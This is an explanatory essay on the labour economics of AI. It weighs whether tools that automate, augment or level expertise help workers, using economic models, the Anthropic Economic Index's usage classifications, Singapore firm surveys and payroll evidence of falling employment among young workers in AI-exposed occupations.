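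Scarcity also depends on demand. If a new technology creates demand for a thousand fibre-optic installers when there are only a hundred, a training tool can add several hundred more and their expertise will still be scarce. Workers' skills and pay can both rise as long as demand stays ahead of supply.

The definition still has a problem, because it refers to the value of expertise and not to workers' incomes. Suppose 100 experts earn $80,000 a year each and 100 other workers earn $40,000. A levelling tool then lets all 200 do the expert job. If pay settles at $65,000, the experts together lose $1.5 million a year and the newcomers gain $2.5 million, so workers as a group are $1 million better off. If pay settles at $55,000, they are $1 million worse off. The expertise loses value in both cases, but anyone who cares about workers' total income would welcome the tool only in the first.

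Gans also doubts that anyone can classify a tool in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop an AI aid that would identify each pupil's difficulties and suggest lesson plans to the teacher. They think it would require new teaching expertise and might lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans hopes so too, but points out that it might instead level expertise by letting more people teach effectively.

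The scarcity of expertise matters even for new tasks. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares the pay of people in new specialties with that of similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, using workers' own descriptions of their jobs. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) puts the average pay premium for new work at about 1.8 per cent in 2011–2023. The premium was nearly 5 per cent for specialties that entered the census index between 2000 and 2018, and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. New work that arose from new technology paid around four times the premium of other new work, but that premium had also disappeared for specialties from the 1970s.

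Autor and colleagues attribute the decline to the spread of expertise as more people learn the work. Employers also require degrees less often as a technology ages. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo traced 6,259 technologies through patents and job advertisements, according to the NBER digest. When a technology is new, 57 per cent of the jobs associated with it require a college degree, but eighty years later only 34 per cent do.

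So Gans is right that expanding a capability tends to lower its price, including capabilities that new technologies call for. A spacecraft mechanic's pay premium would probably fade too. Still, people in the 1940 census who did new work were earning more in 1950 than others who had started on the same pay, which suggests that they had learned something of lasting value. But a single burst of new tasks can't keep the price of expertise up for long, so workers need new tasks to keep arriving.

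### How demand changes the effect on jobs

*There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects more generally that a technology can expand what workers can do, but whether this makes their expertise more valuable depends on how the rest of the economy responds. Fertiliser, for example, lets farmers grow more food without automating anyone's task. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so fertiliser reduces the demand for farm workers.

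A little arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Suppose an installation takes ten hours of work, wages are the only cost, and a nearly free tool cuts the work to five hours. The hourly wage stays the same and competition forces the price down by half. The elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Roughly speaking, purchases rise by e per cent when the price falls by 1 per cent. If e is constant, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2^e. Each installation needs half as much labour, so

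employment is multiplied by 2^e × 1/2 = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Purchases | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, 29 per cent of the jobs disappear, and if it is 2, employment doubles. The result is the same whether a tool makes electricians twice as fast (labour-augmenting) or a machine takes over five of their ten hours (automating), because the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. It also depends on competition. If a company with no rivals kept its price unchanged, purchases would not rise and half the jobs would disappear in either case.

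New technology first helped to preserve bank tellers' jobs and later helped to reduce them. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites cash machines as an invention that seemed likely to eliminate jobs but didn't. They made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Tadepalli agrees but adds that the iPhone later made mobile banking possible, so customers had less need of branches and teller jobs declined. The iPhone contributed to this decline even though, unlike the cash machine, it did not imitate tellers' work.

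The United States patent office's "More Like This" search tool is hard to classify for the same reason. It finds documents similar to one an examiner has already judged relevant, and takes seconds where the older system took hours. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker, because examiners could use the time saved to compare inventions more deeply. If they only do the same work faster, the tool may just save labour. Tadepalli objects that the classification then depends on whether the office hires fewer examiners, which nobody can learn by studying the software.

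Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this, since they themselves rate the cable stripper as ambiguous because of falling prices. Tadepalli acknowledges this but thinks their rhetoric goes beyond what their framework supports. He is right about the number of jobs, which no one can predict from a tool's label without an estimate of demand.

### What demand doesn't change

The five kinds are more useful for predicting how an industry divides its income. Suppose electricians earn $30 an hour, so the ten-hour installation costs $300. A machine then takes over five of those hours, and its owner charges $50 per installation. The price falls to $200, of which the electricians receive $150. If the elasticity of demand is 2, purchases rise enough to increase the electricians' total hours by about 12 per cent. If it is 0.5, their hours fall by about 39 per cent. In both cases, their share of what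 customers pay falls from all of it to three-quarters.

Here too, the labour share depends more on how much the company pays for a tool than on whether the tool is called labour-augmenting. If the company paid $50 per installation for software that made electricians twice as fast, the software's owner would take the same quarter. The prediction that labour-augmenting tools leave the labour share roughly unchanged is reasonable for a cable stripper, because it costs very little per job. The prediction is less safe for AI software if the developer can charge for much of the time it saves. For the whole economy, the labour share also depends on where customers spend the money they save, since some industries pay out more of their income in wages than others.

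The strongest remaining prediction is that AI makes expertise more valuable when it takes over the simpler work around it, and less valuable when it takes over the expert work itself. Suppose half the cost of an installation pays a certified electrician to plan the wiring and the other half pays helpers to do simpler work. A nearly free machine takes over one half, the price falls by half, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. If the machine does the helpers' work, demand for the electrician's time rises by 41 per cent. If it does the planning, demand for the electrician falls to zero and demand for helpers rises by 41 per cent. Total spending on labour falls by 29 per cent in both cases. A different elasticity would change the size of these effects, but the electrician would still gain from a machine that does the helpers' work and lose from one that does the planning.

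Many jobs combine harder and easier tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that when automation removes the easier tasks, the job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. When it removes the harder ones, more people can do the job, and the newcomers tend to push wages down. In occupational data covering four decades, wages rose and employment fell where automation removed easier tasks, and the opposite happened where it removed harder ones. An occupation can therefore grow while its expertise loses value.

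Task-creating technology still best deserves the pro-worker label, because it adds demand for expertise where there was none. But calling it "unambiguously" pro-worker is too strong if that means nobody loses. Smartphones created skilled work for app developers, and some of those apps gave bank customers a reason to stop visiting tellers.

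## Can automating a task help most workers?

When a machine takes over a scarce skill, experts lose the premium they earned for it, but several times as many people may gain access to better work. Agrawal and colleagues call this the Turing Transformation, and they made the same case in *Science*, in *Do we want less automation?* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023).

Acemoglu and colleagues rate such expertise-levelling tools as ambiguous for workers. A model with only two tasks shows what the effect depends on.

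### A job with two tasks

Agrawal and colleagues adapted their model from one that Acemoglu had used to study the harms of AI. A product needs equal amounts of two tasks, as a taxi ride needs someone to find the route and someone to drive. If y1 and y2 are the amounts of each task, output is

Y = min(y1, y2)

so extra work on one task is useless without more of the other. Everyone has two hours to work. In an hour, anybody can do one unit of task 2 (driving). A skilled worker can also do one unit of task 1 (navigation) in an hour, but a generic worker manages only a small amount, x. There are n workers for every skilled one, and anyone can earn w an hour in self-employment.

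Suppose that a unit of output sells for 1, that w is 0.3 and that x is 0.2. A skilled worker who spends an hour on each task produces 1. She could earn 0.6 elsewhere, so her pay will be between 0.6 and 1, and closer to 1 if skilled workers are scarce. A generic worker who tried to do both tasks would need 1.2 hours to produce 0.2, but he could earn 0.36 elsewhere in that time, so no firm hires him.

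The two could also specialise, but splitting the job reduces each worker's productivity by a fraction b, because they have to coordinate and no longer learn from doing both tasks. If b is 0.3, the pair produces 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Working separately, they produce 1.6, which is her 1 plus the 0.6 he earns elsewhere. So the job isn't split, and only skilled workers get it.

Now an AI system can do task 1 at a cost of c = 0.4 per unit. A worker with the AI spends both hours on task 2 and still loses 30 per cent to coordination, so output is 1.4. The AI costs 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56, which leaves 0.84. In general,

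value per worker after paying for the AI = 2 × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

This is more than the 0.6 that a generic worker earns elsewhere, so firms can afford to hire people they used to turn away. With three workers for every skilled one, the results are:

| | Before AI | With AI, workers keep the surplus | With AI, workers get only their outside wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 0.6 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
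| Each of two generic workers | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| All three | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2.52 | 1.8 |

In the middle column, the skilled worker loses up to 0.16 and the other two gain 0.24 each, so total labour income rises even if she was earning the maximum before. Pay also becomes more equal.

In this example, employers would do even better if the skilled worker kept working without the AI, since she produces 1 without it and only 0.84 with it. If only the other two used it, the three would generate 2.68 in total. Agrawal and colleagues consider only a switch by the whole sector. With these numbers, a skilled worker would produce more with the AI only if it cost less than about 0.29 per unit. Above that price, any fall in her pay comes from a weaker bargaining position, because she is still more productive than the newcomers.

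### Who keeps the surplus?

The favourable result depends on workers receiving everything left over after the firm has paid for the AI. Agrawal and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that every worker is now in demand, so firms have to compete for them. If firms could instead fill the new jobs at the outside wage, the newcomers would gain nothing and the skilled worker could lose her whole premium (right-hand column).

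Acemoglu's version has only skilled workers, so n is 1. No firm adopts the AI, because it would cut each worker's output from 1 to 0.84. But an employer can still threaten to adopt it. The firm could fill the narrower job at a wage of 0.6 and keep 0.24, so it won't employ a skilled worker to do both tasks unless it keeps at least 0.24. The threat therefore caps her pay at 0.76, almost a quarter less than the maximum of 1 she could earn if the AI didn't exist.

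This gloomy result depends on the opposite assumption about bargaining. If people in the narrower job could insist on the full 0.84, the firm would gain nothing by switching, so it couldn't credibly threaten to switch, and skilled workers could go on earning 1. The two versions of the model therefore differ both in how many people the AI lets in and in who has more bargaining power.

The model also keeps the price of the product fixed. With three workers, output rises from 1 to 4.2, and few industries could sell four times as much without cutting their prices. If the price fell by more than about 29 per cent, and the AI's cost fell by the same proportion, the newcomers would earn less than in their old work. Customers, many of whom are workers too, would benefit from the lower price, but that benefit is separate from the effect on pay.

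### Taxis and ride-hailing

Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass the Knowledge, a test on the city's streets. Most candidates study for three or four years, which measurably changes their brains. Agrawal and colleagues treat navigation apps as a clear Turing Transformation, in which the app finds the route and the worker still drives. They count about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in the United States in 2018 and more than ten times as many people driving for Uber a few years later.

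The incumbents' earnings fell, as the model predicts, but the newcomers' gain is harder to establish. Someone who drives for Uber on Saturday nights counts as one driver, so the two totals aren't comparable. People presumably drive because they prefer it to their alternatives, but the number of drivers doesn't show how much better off they are, especially after paying for the car and fuel. Ride-hailing companies also matched drivers with passengers and let people work without a taxi licence, so some of the new jobs would probably have appeared even without automated navigation.

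Such tools could bring everyone down to low pay. In an interview for TIME's *A hidden upside of AI automation*, Gans accepted that navigation software wiped out the taxi driver's pay premium but thought most jobs would turn out differently. An immigrant who is a good gardener may lose customers because his emails are in poor English. If AI writes the emails, he can earn money from gardening, and native speakers lose a little of their advantage. This case differs from taxi driving because gardening is itself a skill, whereas most adults can already drive. Newcomers should do better when the remaining task is hard to learn and the automated task was only keeping them out.

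Translation on eBay is a clearer example, because researchers measured the effect on sellers whom language barriers had held back. When the site introduced machine translation, sellers' exports rose by 17.5 per cent, according to a study that Agrawal and colleagues cite. The sellers still did the selling themselves. The figure doesn't measure what human translators lost.

### An AI assistant in a call centre

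The most detailed evidence comes from the software company whose support agents received suggested replies from an AI assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' questions by text chat. The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It had few licences and only two people to train users, so agents on the same team got access at different times. The researchers compared how agents' results changed after they got access with how results changed among agents who didn't yet have it.

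Managers chose which agents got the tool first, and those agents were already somewhat better than the ones who never got it. Comparing changes in performance removes any such difference that stays constant. Results were similar in a pilot where the company picked agents at random, although only 22 agents got the tool.

The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, from just under 2. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, but neither the most skilled fifth nor agents with over a year's experience solved more problems per hour, and the quality of the experienced agents' work fell slightly. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 solutions an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The assistant was also more useful for moderately rare problems than for the most common ones, which even novices knew how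 to handle.

The agents may have made these gains by learning, or by copying suggestions they couldn't have produced themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the system's breakdowns to find out which. In September 2020, for example, an engineer testing the system crashed it, and for a few hours almost no chats came with suggestions. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly faster during a breakdown than before they had it. After three months of use, they were clearly faster even during a breakdown. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

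This is good evidence that some people learned from the tool, but the estimates are imprecise. Breakdowns were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. Also, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long those chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

Agrawal and colleagues present the call centre as another Turing Transformation, in which the remaining task is to explain the answer politely. The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues supports their argument about productivity, but it covered only people who already had the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring, so they couldn't see whether the AI opened the work to anyone new. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's pay, so faster agents may have earned more, at least until the company raised its targets. The company could later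 respond by hiring more novices or, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn, by developing AI that replaces them.

The best agents have a particular reason to complain, because their methods helped raise everyone else's productivity. The developer trained the assistant on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for such data. The top agents also began following the assistant's suggestions more often, although doing so slightly worsened their results. If they stop working out their own answers, the developer will have fewer good new examples to train on.

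### Computers and the internet

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that augmentation can widen inequality, citing the internet as well as computers. The internet sends information between millions of devices, which no person could do. But information is most valuable to those who can interpret and act on it, and studies of broadband and of local wages found that the benefits went mainly to educated workers and already prosperous places.

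AI may affect a different group, relatively well-paid workers. The most common verbs in machine-learning patents include "recognize", "predict" and "detect", and the economist Michael Webb found that these also describe what such workers do. Automating these tasks could narrow pay gaps by lowering pay at the top. This would be a Turing Transformation only if lower-paid workers also got better work.

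The history of computers is a strong argument against judging a technology by whether it copies a human ability, but a weaker one against Acemoglu and colleagues, who classify technologies by their effect on tasks and expertise. By their standard, software that took over bookkeeping was automation, whatever else computers made possible. Agrawal and colleagues concede that many people call computerisation automation and say they don't want to take a strong stand on which label fits.

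### What happens to the rest of the job?

In the two-task model, the remaining work stays the same. In practice, people who no longer do one task can do the others better. The economist Michael Kremer described production as a chain of essential tasks in which doing one badly can ruin the whole result. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies his idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time.

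Suppose a job has three tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. A worker has one hour, and the quality of each task equals the fraction of the hour she spends on it. Her output is highest when she spends a third of the hour on each task, which gives 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. A machine then takes over one task and does it exactly as well as she did. She can now spend half an hour on each of the other two, so output rises to 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, more than twice as much.

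| Tasks done by the machine, at quality 1/3 | Worker's time | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 hour on each of three | 1/27 |
| One | 1/2 hour on each of two | 1/12 |
| Two | 1 hour on one | 1/9 |
| All three | None | 1/27 |

Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Once the worker spends the whole hour on the last task, replacing her there would cut output by two-thirds unless the machine improved. Ignoring its cost, even a machine that did one task at quality 0.15, less than half as well as she did, would raise output slightly.

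This is why Gans and Goldfarb think that exposure indexes, which measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate job losses when the tasks depend on each other. In this example, the worker's remaining work became more valuable at the first step and her pay could rise, even though counting tasks would imply that she had lost a third of her job.

The number of jobs still depends on demand. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that lawyers who no longer review documents might give better advice and attract more clients, or there might be less work and fewer lawyers. If each case took a tenth as much of a lawyer's time, clients would have to bring ten times as many cases to keep every lawyer employed. Under the focus mechanism, lawyers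 would spend some of the saved time on each case, so fewer extra cases would be needed, but only if clients are willing to pay for the extra care.

Wages also become harder to predict as machines come close to doing every task in a job. The worker's contribution may be most valuable just when her employer can credibly threaten to do without her. Gans adds that payroll records may not show how work changes before then, since people may fill the time they save with more intense work or a longer day.

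### Weak and strong bundles

When AI automates one of a job's tasks, firms don't have to keep the remaining tasks together. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate its tasks. In their model, AI can help a person with a task inside the job, or do the task alone and leave the rest to the person. If separating the tasks costs little, the job is a weak bundle. AI takes over one part, and each worker can use the time saved to serve more customers, so there are too many workers unless demand grows enough. If separating them costs a lot, the job is a strong bundle. AI then improves the person's work, but the person still sells the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

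Garicano's Silicon Continent essay *The task is not the job* describes three things that make a bundle strong. First, sometimes nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A manager at a customer-service firm in Hangzhou explained that splitting routine questions from delicate ones would mean constantly switching between the AI and a person, which would cost too much. Second, doing one task can improve another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. Third, when several contributors produce one result, clients and regulators want a person who is answerable for it.

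The same essay contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013 two Oxford researchers put the probability that accountants and auditors would be automated at 94 per cent. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and official projections show their number growing by 5 per cent in the decade to 2034, while the number of clerks falls by 6 per cent. An accountant interprets the law for a particular client and signs the audit, whereas software can take over recording transactions fairly easily. The contrast fits the theory, but these changes are only projected, and many other things affect demand for accountants.

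Travel agents lost the weak part of their bundle when customers began booking online. Employment is more than 60 per cent below its peak, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano attributes this rise to the remaining agents moving into planning expensive trips. That is plausible, but the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left and nobody else's pay had changed. Either way, automation did little to help the majority who no longer work as travel agents.

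The two-task model already represents the strength of a bundle as the coordination loss b. With the other numbers unchanged, firms adopt the AI only if b is below 0.5. At b = 0.6, a worker with the AI would generate 0.48, less than the 0.6 available elsewhere, so skilled workers would keep their jobs and generic workers would stay shut out. Garicano and colleagues welcome this protection for workers, but it is also the barrier to newcomers that a Turing Transformation removes.

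Protection can also harm people already in the industry. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a bundle can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task. For instance, if a law firm's partners must remain responsible for the whole case, they might do the research themselves with AI and stop hiring juniors for it.

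Strong bundles can weaken. In a July 2026 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano argued that the real threat to workers is unbundling, not automation as such. As it becomes cheaper to pass work between people and AI, firms can reduce jobs to a few remaining tasks that many more people can do, and the pay premium collapses. An AI system no better at diagnosis than last year's could still displace more experts if handing cases over to it had become easier.

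### Skill at doing and skill at judging

Even if a job stays whole, the people who do it may not gain equally. Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a person who uses such a tool to improve a piece of work step by step. In the model, implementation skill is the ability to carry out an improvement, such as drawing a revised design. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be better. Payoff judgement is knowing what to do with a result, such as how to treat a disease after diagnosing it.

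In a worked version of their model, the value of a person's work, after subtracting the cost of their effort, is

value = G × (k × s + t / s)

where s is implementation skill, from just above 0 to 1, and t is the quality of the tool. G measures opportunity judgement. It is 1 for someone with a one-in-two chance of spotting each next improvement and 2 for someone with a two-in-three chance. The letter k combines payoff judgement with the size of each improvement.

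Suppose k is 8 and two people have the same judgement (G = 1) but skills of 1 and 0.5. Without a tool, their work is worth 8 and 4. A tool of quality 1 raises these values to 9 and 6, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3. If two people instead both have a skill of 1 but G values of 1 and 2, their work is worth 8 and 16 without the tool and 9 and 18 with it. The gap grows from 8 to 9, although the ratio stays at two to one. A tool that replaces skill at doing a task is worth most to people who lack that skill, and worth more to people who find more uses for the tool.

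Agrawal and colleagues therefore predict that if people differ enough in implementation skill, better tools will at first narrow inequality and later widen it. The call-centre results would then belong to the early phase. The prediction may not hold for pay, because in this version of the model the tool only saves effort. The quality of the work doesn't change, so an employer who pays for results might not pay more.

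Some direct evidence supports both effects. In a university debating competition, a researcher gave randomly chosen participants an AI tool, which helped weaker debaters make clearer arguments and stronger ones improve in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. But a study of small businesses in Kenya found that AI advice did not help the owners who were already doing worst. Expertise-levelling may therefore miss people who lack the judgement to use the advice.

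Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that better tools can make full automation less attractive. A firm that automates a whole process has to specify its judgement in advance, while a person with a tool can adapt, and better tools make that person more productive. But this conclusion holds only if the automated system's judgement stays the same as the tools improve. Progress in AI can improve both, in which case full automation could become more or less attractive.

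### When the argument fails

A Turing Transformation can end if a machine takes over the remaining task. In the two-task example, a worker using the AI produces 1.4 units. If a second machine can do task 2 for less than about 0.43 per unit, firms will pay the worker less than the 0.6 she could earn elsewhere. Driverless taxis could replace ride-hailing drivers in this way, and the taxi drivers whom the ride-hailing drivers undercut would not get their old premium back.

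The AI's seller may also take the gain. The cost of 0.4 per unit is the seller's price, and generic workers will stay in the new job until that price reaches about 0.57. A seller without competitors could charge just under that amount and collect almost all of the 0.24 that each newcomer would otherwise gain. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether AI companies will have that much market power. The newcomers' wages therefore depend on competition among AI suppliers as well as among employers.

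Finally, there may be too few newcomers to outweigh what the experts lose. If the whole sector switches to the AI and workers keep the surplus, total labour income exceeds its previous maximum only when there are more than about 1.7 workers for every skilled one. Medicine looks promising because Agrawal and colleagues count 760,000 doctors and surgeons in the United States and 3 million registered nurses, many of whom could do more if AI handled diagnosis. But the gain depends on how many people can enter the work, and a nurse with an excellent diagnostic tool benefits little from it if the law doesn't let her prescribe the treatment.

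## Is AI at work automating or augmenting so far, and what has happened to jobs?

Payroll records up to June 2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI in the United States. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, the number of workers in their early twenties has fallen by about a tenth since late 2022. Logs of AI use show both automation and augmentation. The mix varies between products and is a poor guide to what happens to jobs.

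### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Much of the evidence on how people use AI at work comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. Software built on Claude reads a sample of anonymised conversations, matches each one to a task in a US government catalogue of occupations, and assigns the conversation to one of five types. For the first report (Handa et al.), people also checked these classifications.

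| Type | What the user does | Anthropic's label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a draft together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check their own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

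Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration, and the totals for automation and augmentation depend heavily on how they are classified. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) uses data from the Index but counts feedback loops as augmentation, so it classes 78.7 per cent of interactions as augmentation. Anthropic's own rule counts feedback loops, which make up 32.5 per cent of the total, as automation. Under that rule, the augmentation share would be about 46 per cent, and most interactions would count as automation.

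### The split so far

On Claude.ai, where people chat with the model directly, the split has stayed close to even. The January 2026 report from Anthropic gives the figures for 2025:

| Claude.ai conversations | Automation | Augmentation | Directive type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Some conversations fit neither label. In August people seemed to be handing over more work as the models improved, but about half of the rise in automation had reversed by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of past conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate, but it still thinks the underlying trend is towards automation. By February 2026 the augmentation share had risen slightly to 53 per cent, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

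Experience with AI doesn't seem to make people delegate more in these chats. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude and less likely to hand it over. Anthropic had earlier guessed the opposite. The comparison leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up, so the difference may reflect who keeps using Claude as much as what they learn from using it.

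Businesses that build Claude into their own software use it mostly for automation. Their programs send requests to Claude through an application programming interface (API), without anyone typing in a chat window. In August 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of this traffic as automation and 12 per cent as augmentation. Automation was the more common pattern for 97 per cent of the tasks that businesses sent through the API, compared with 47 per cent of tasks on Claude.ai.

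The automation share of API traffic then "decreased sharply" by February 2026, according to Anthropic's March report. The drop is hard to interpret because a growing part of the traffic came from Claude Code, a tool that writes software with little supervision. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. The share could therefore fall even if programmers were delegating more.

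The newest edition, from June 2026, addresses this problem by rating how much of the decision-making people leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. For example, producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. As work moves from chat windows to agents, the near-even split on Claude.ai describes a shrinking share of AI use.

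### Why the labels don't measure demand for workers

The blog posts also show why these labels differ from what economists mean by automation and augmentation. Suppose a company used to pay a freelance writer for its posts, and an employee now produces them with Claude. This would count as automation if the employee needed one prompt, and probably as augmentation if they needed 13 rounds of chat, but the writer loses the work in both cases.

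Delegating tasks to AI can also raise demand for a worker. If a surveyor has Claude translate her reports, the log records automation, but she may win foreign clients who need more surveying. Handa and colleagues similarly noted in the first report that automating simple tasks can extend what people can do if a person directs the wider work. Some API traffic may also be work that no one did before because paying a person to do it would have cost too much.

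For wages, it is more useful to look at which tasks people hand over. In its January report, Anthropic calculated what would remain of various jobs without the tasks it had seen Claude perform. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases and payments, so their work would need less skill. Property managers' work would need more skill, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. Online booking did almost the reverse to travel agents' work. But the calculation assumes that workers stop doing every task Claude helps with, which is far from what the logs show.

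### What firms report

Surveys of firms come closer to measuring jobs, although their percentages are easy to misread. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower surveyed 2,560 private-sector establishments with 486,600 workers between January and March 2026. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports that 28.5 per cent of them had adopted AI, but this includes 7.4 per cent that were only planning to use it. Another 6.0 per cent were running trials, 11.3 per cent had employees actively using AI, and 3.8 per cent had integrated it into their processes.

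Soon also reports that, among the roughly 21 per cent of firms that were at least trying AI out, 18.9 per cent had redesigned jobs and 6.2 per cent had reduced headcount. Across all firms, roughly 4 per cent had redesigned jobs because of AI and 1.3 per cent had cut staff.

| Change after adopting AI | Share of firms piloting or using AI | Approximate share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigned jobs | 18.9% | 4.0% |
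| Created AI-related jobs | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| Moved workers to new roles | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| Hired less | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| Reduced headcount | 6.2% | 1.3% |

Soon concludes that AI is complementing workers rather than replacing them. Large job losses would be hard to reconcile with these answers, but the survey counted firms, not workers. About 76 per cent of firms with more than 500 employees had adopted AI, against 24 per cent of those with fewer than 25. Larger adopters were also more likely to report changes to their workforce, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Breakdown of AI adopting firms* (2026). The changes may therefore affect a larger share of workers than of firms. The survey also didn't measure whether redesigned jobs became better or worse for the people who hold them.

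Firms' own impressions of productivity need similar caution. Of the firms piloting or using AI, 70.7 per cent named higher productivity as its main effect on employees' work. But a study by Singapore's trade ministry, described in NTU's *Revenue, employment improve with business AI use* (2026), found no gain in productivity or profit yet. In the year after firms adopted AI, their revenue rose by 16 per cent and their employment by 8 per cent. Those results are encouraging for workers, but AI may not have caused the growth, since firms about to expand may be more likely to buy new technology.

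Interviews suggest one reason a survey might find few job cuts. People at companies Anthropic studied in November 2026 said the most valuable uses often required reorganising roles around AI, which takes longer than buying the software. Few firms in Singapore have reorganised roles in this way.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of a change in employment comes from the payroll data of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could affect. The exposed occupations include software developers and customer service staff.

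Employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it grew by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

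Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published these findings in August 2025, reporting a headline relative decline of 13 per cent. That figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, so it isn't comparable with the new figure. On the simpler measure, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025 and has since grown by four percentage points. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a gap of this size hardly affects total employment.

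The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. So far, at least in these firms, the people affected have mostly been those looking for a first job, who aren't included in layoff counts. Many people fear job losses instead. In Anthropic's April 2026 survey of Claude users, more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year.

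Pay has changed much less. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits is not clearly related to exposure. Employers may be slow to change wages, or AI may be removing both easy and expert tasks, with opposite effects on pay. The data also exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

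### Do automating uses reduce employment?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the type of use matters by comparing each occupation's employment growth with its total Claude use and the shares of that use that Anthropic classed as automation and augmentation. An occupation whose automation share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations) had about 10 per cent lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The relationship weakened steadily with age. A higher augmentation share was not clearly related to growth among young workers, but went with about 2 per cent faster growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

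The result held with usage data from later reports in place of the early 2025 data, with an estimate of about 8 per cent for the youngest group. This is the best evidence so far that the distinction between automation and augmentation in the logs is related to employment. The labels can be wrong for many individual conversations and still be informative about an occupation on average.

But the finding doesn't show that switching an occupation from automating to augmenting tools would save its entry-level jobs. People may delegate most to AI in occupations where junior work was already routine and easy to specify, and firms might have cut hiring there whichever kind of tool they used.

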